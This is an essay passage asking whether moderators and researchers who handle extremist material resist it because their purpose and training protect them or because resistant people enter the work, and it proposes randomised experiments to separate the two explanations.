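There are two main explanations for why so few people who handle extremist material seem to adopt its values. Their purpose, training and colleagues may protect them, or they may have been unlikely converts from the start. Comparing them with the general public can't settle the question, because the difference combines two things:

observed difference = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₀ − P)

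A₁ is the workers' average support for an extremist view, A₀ is what their average would have been without the job, and P is the public's average. The first bracket is the effect of the job and the second is the effect of selection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public averages 20 on a 100-point scale, and that moderators average 14 but would have averaged 8 in another job. The moderators' average is then 6 points below the public's, even though the job raised their support for the view by 6 points.

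Selection is probably a large part of the explanation for researchers. Many REASSURE interviewees had chosen the field because they wanted to understand political violence or help prevent it. One senior academic told prospective students what they would see and asked whether they could cope, so that "they self-selected". She was screening for resilience rather than politics, but people who want to spend years exposing neo-Nazis are already unlikely to join them.

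Most researchers never received formal training, so it can't explain much of their apparent resistance. Colleagues and a sense of purpose are more plausible explanations. Almost all the REASSURE interviewees thought the benefits of their work outweighed the personal harms, and eight recommended keeping an analytical distance from the material. One found jihadist violence easier to watch when he understood the religious reasoning behind it. His account describes instrumental exposure well, but it shows only how he coped with the violence, not whether the same distance protects against persuasion.

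The best evidence for protection comes from the randomised experiments on judging hateful posts and rating headlines for accuracy. Selection can't explain their results, but the experiments measured effects only within a single session.

Moderators are probably less selected for their politics than researchers are, since many come from ordinary customer service jobs. Most of the testimony about people coming to believe conspiracy theories or moving to the far right comes from moderators. This fits the selection explanation, but it also fits the protection explanation, because moderators have less control over their work and less time to think about each post.

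People who test AI systems may be a useful third group. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares moderators with red-teamers, who try to make AI models produce harmful content so that developers can fix the problem. Red-teamers have a clear protective purpose, but they help create the material as well as judge it. Language models seem to change more when they produce a viewpoint as the assistant's own reply than when they read it in a document, and it would be worth testing whether something similar happens to people.

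An experiment could test whether purpose and training protect professionals who handle extremist texts, or whether people who are already resistant tend to enter the work. Researchers would recruit both professionals and members of the public, then randomly assign people within each group to assess extremist texts as part of a trained team, read the same texts with no task, or read harmless texts. If purpose and training protect people, those who assess the texts should change less than those who only read them, in both groups. If the difference comes from who enters the work, professionals should change little even without a task, while members of the public should change with or without one. Both explanations could be partly right, and the results would show how much each contributes.

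Such an experiment would have to use milder material than moderators see. Lakomy and Bożek left execution videos out of their own experiment, and thought an ethics committee would be very unlikely to let them show terrorist propaganda to inexperienced researchers. Calm written propaganda would be safer and may also be a better test of persuasion.

A moderation company could study the effects of longer exposure without showing anyone additional material. It could give every recruit counselling and randomly assign teams to learn to recognise and rebut extremist arguments either in their first month or after six months.

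Researchers should measure gradual changes in attitudes and decisions instead of counting how many people become extremists. If 2% of moderators without the training became extremists, compared with 1% of those with it, a study would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
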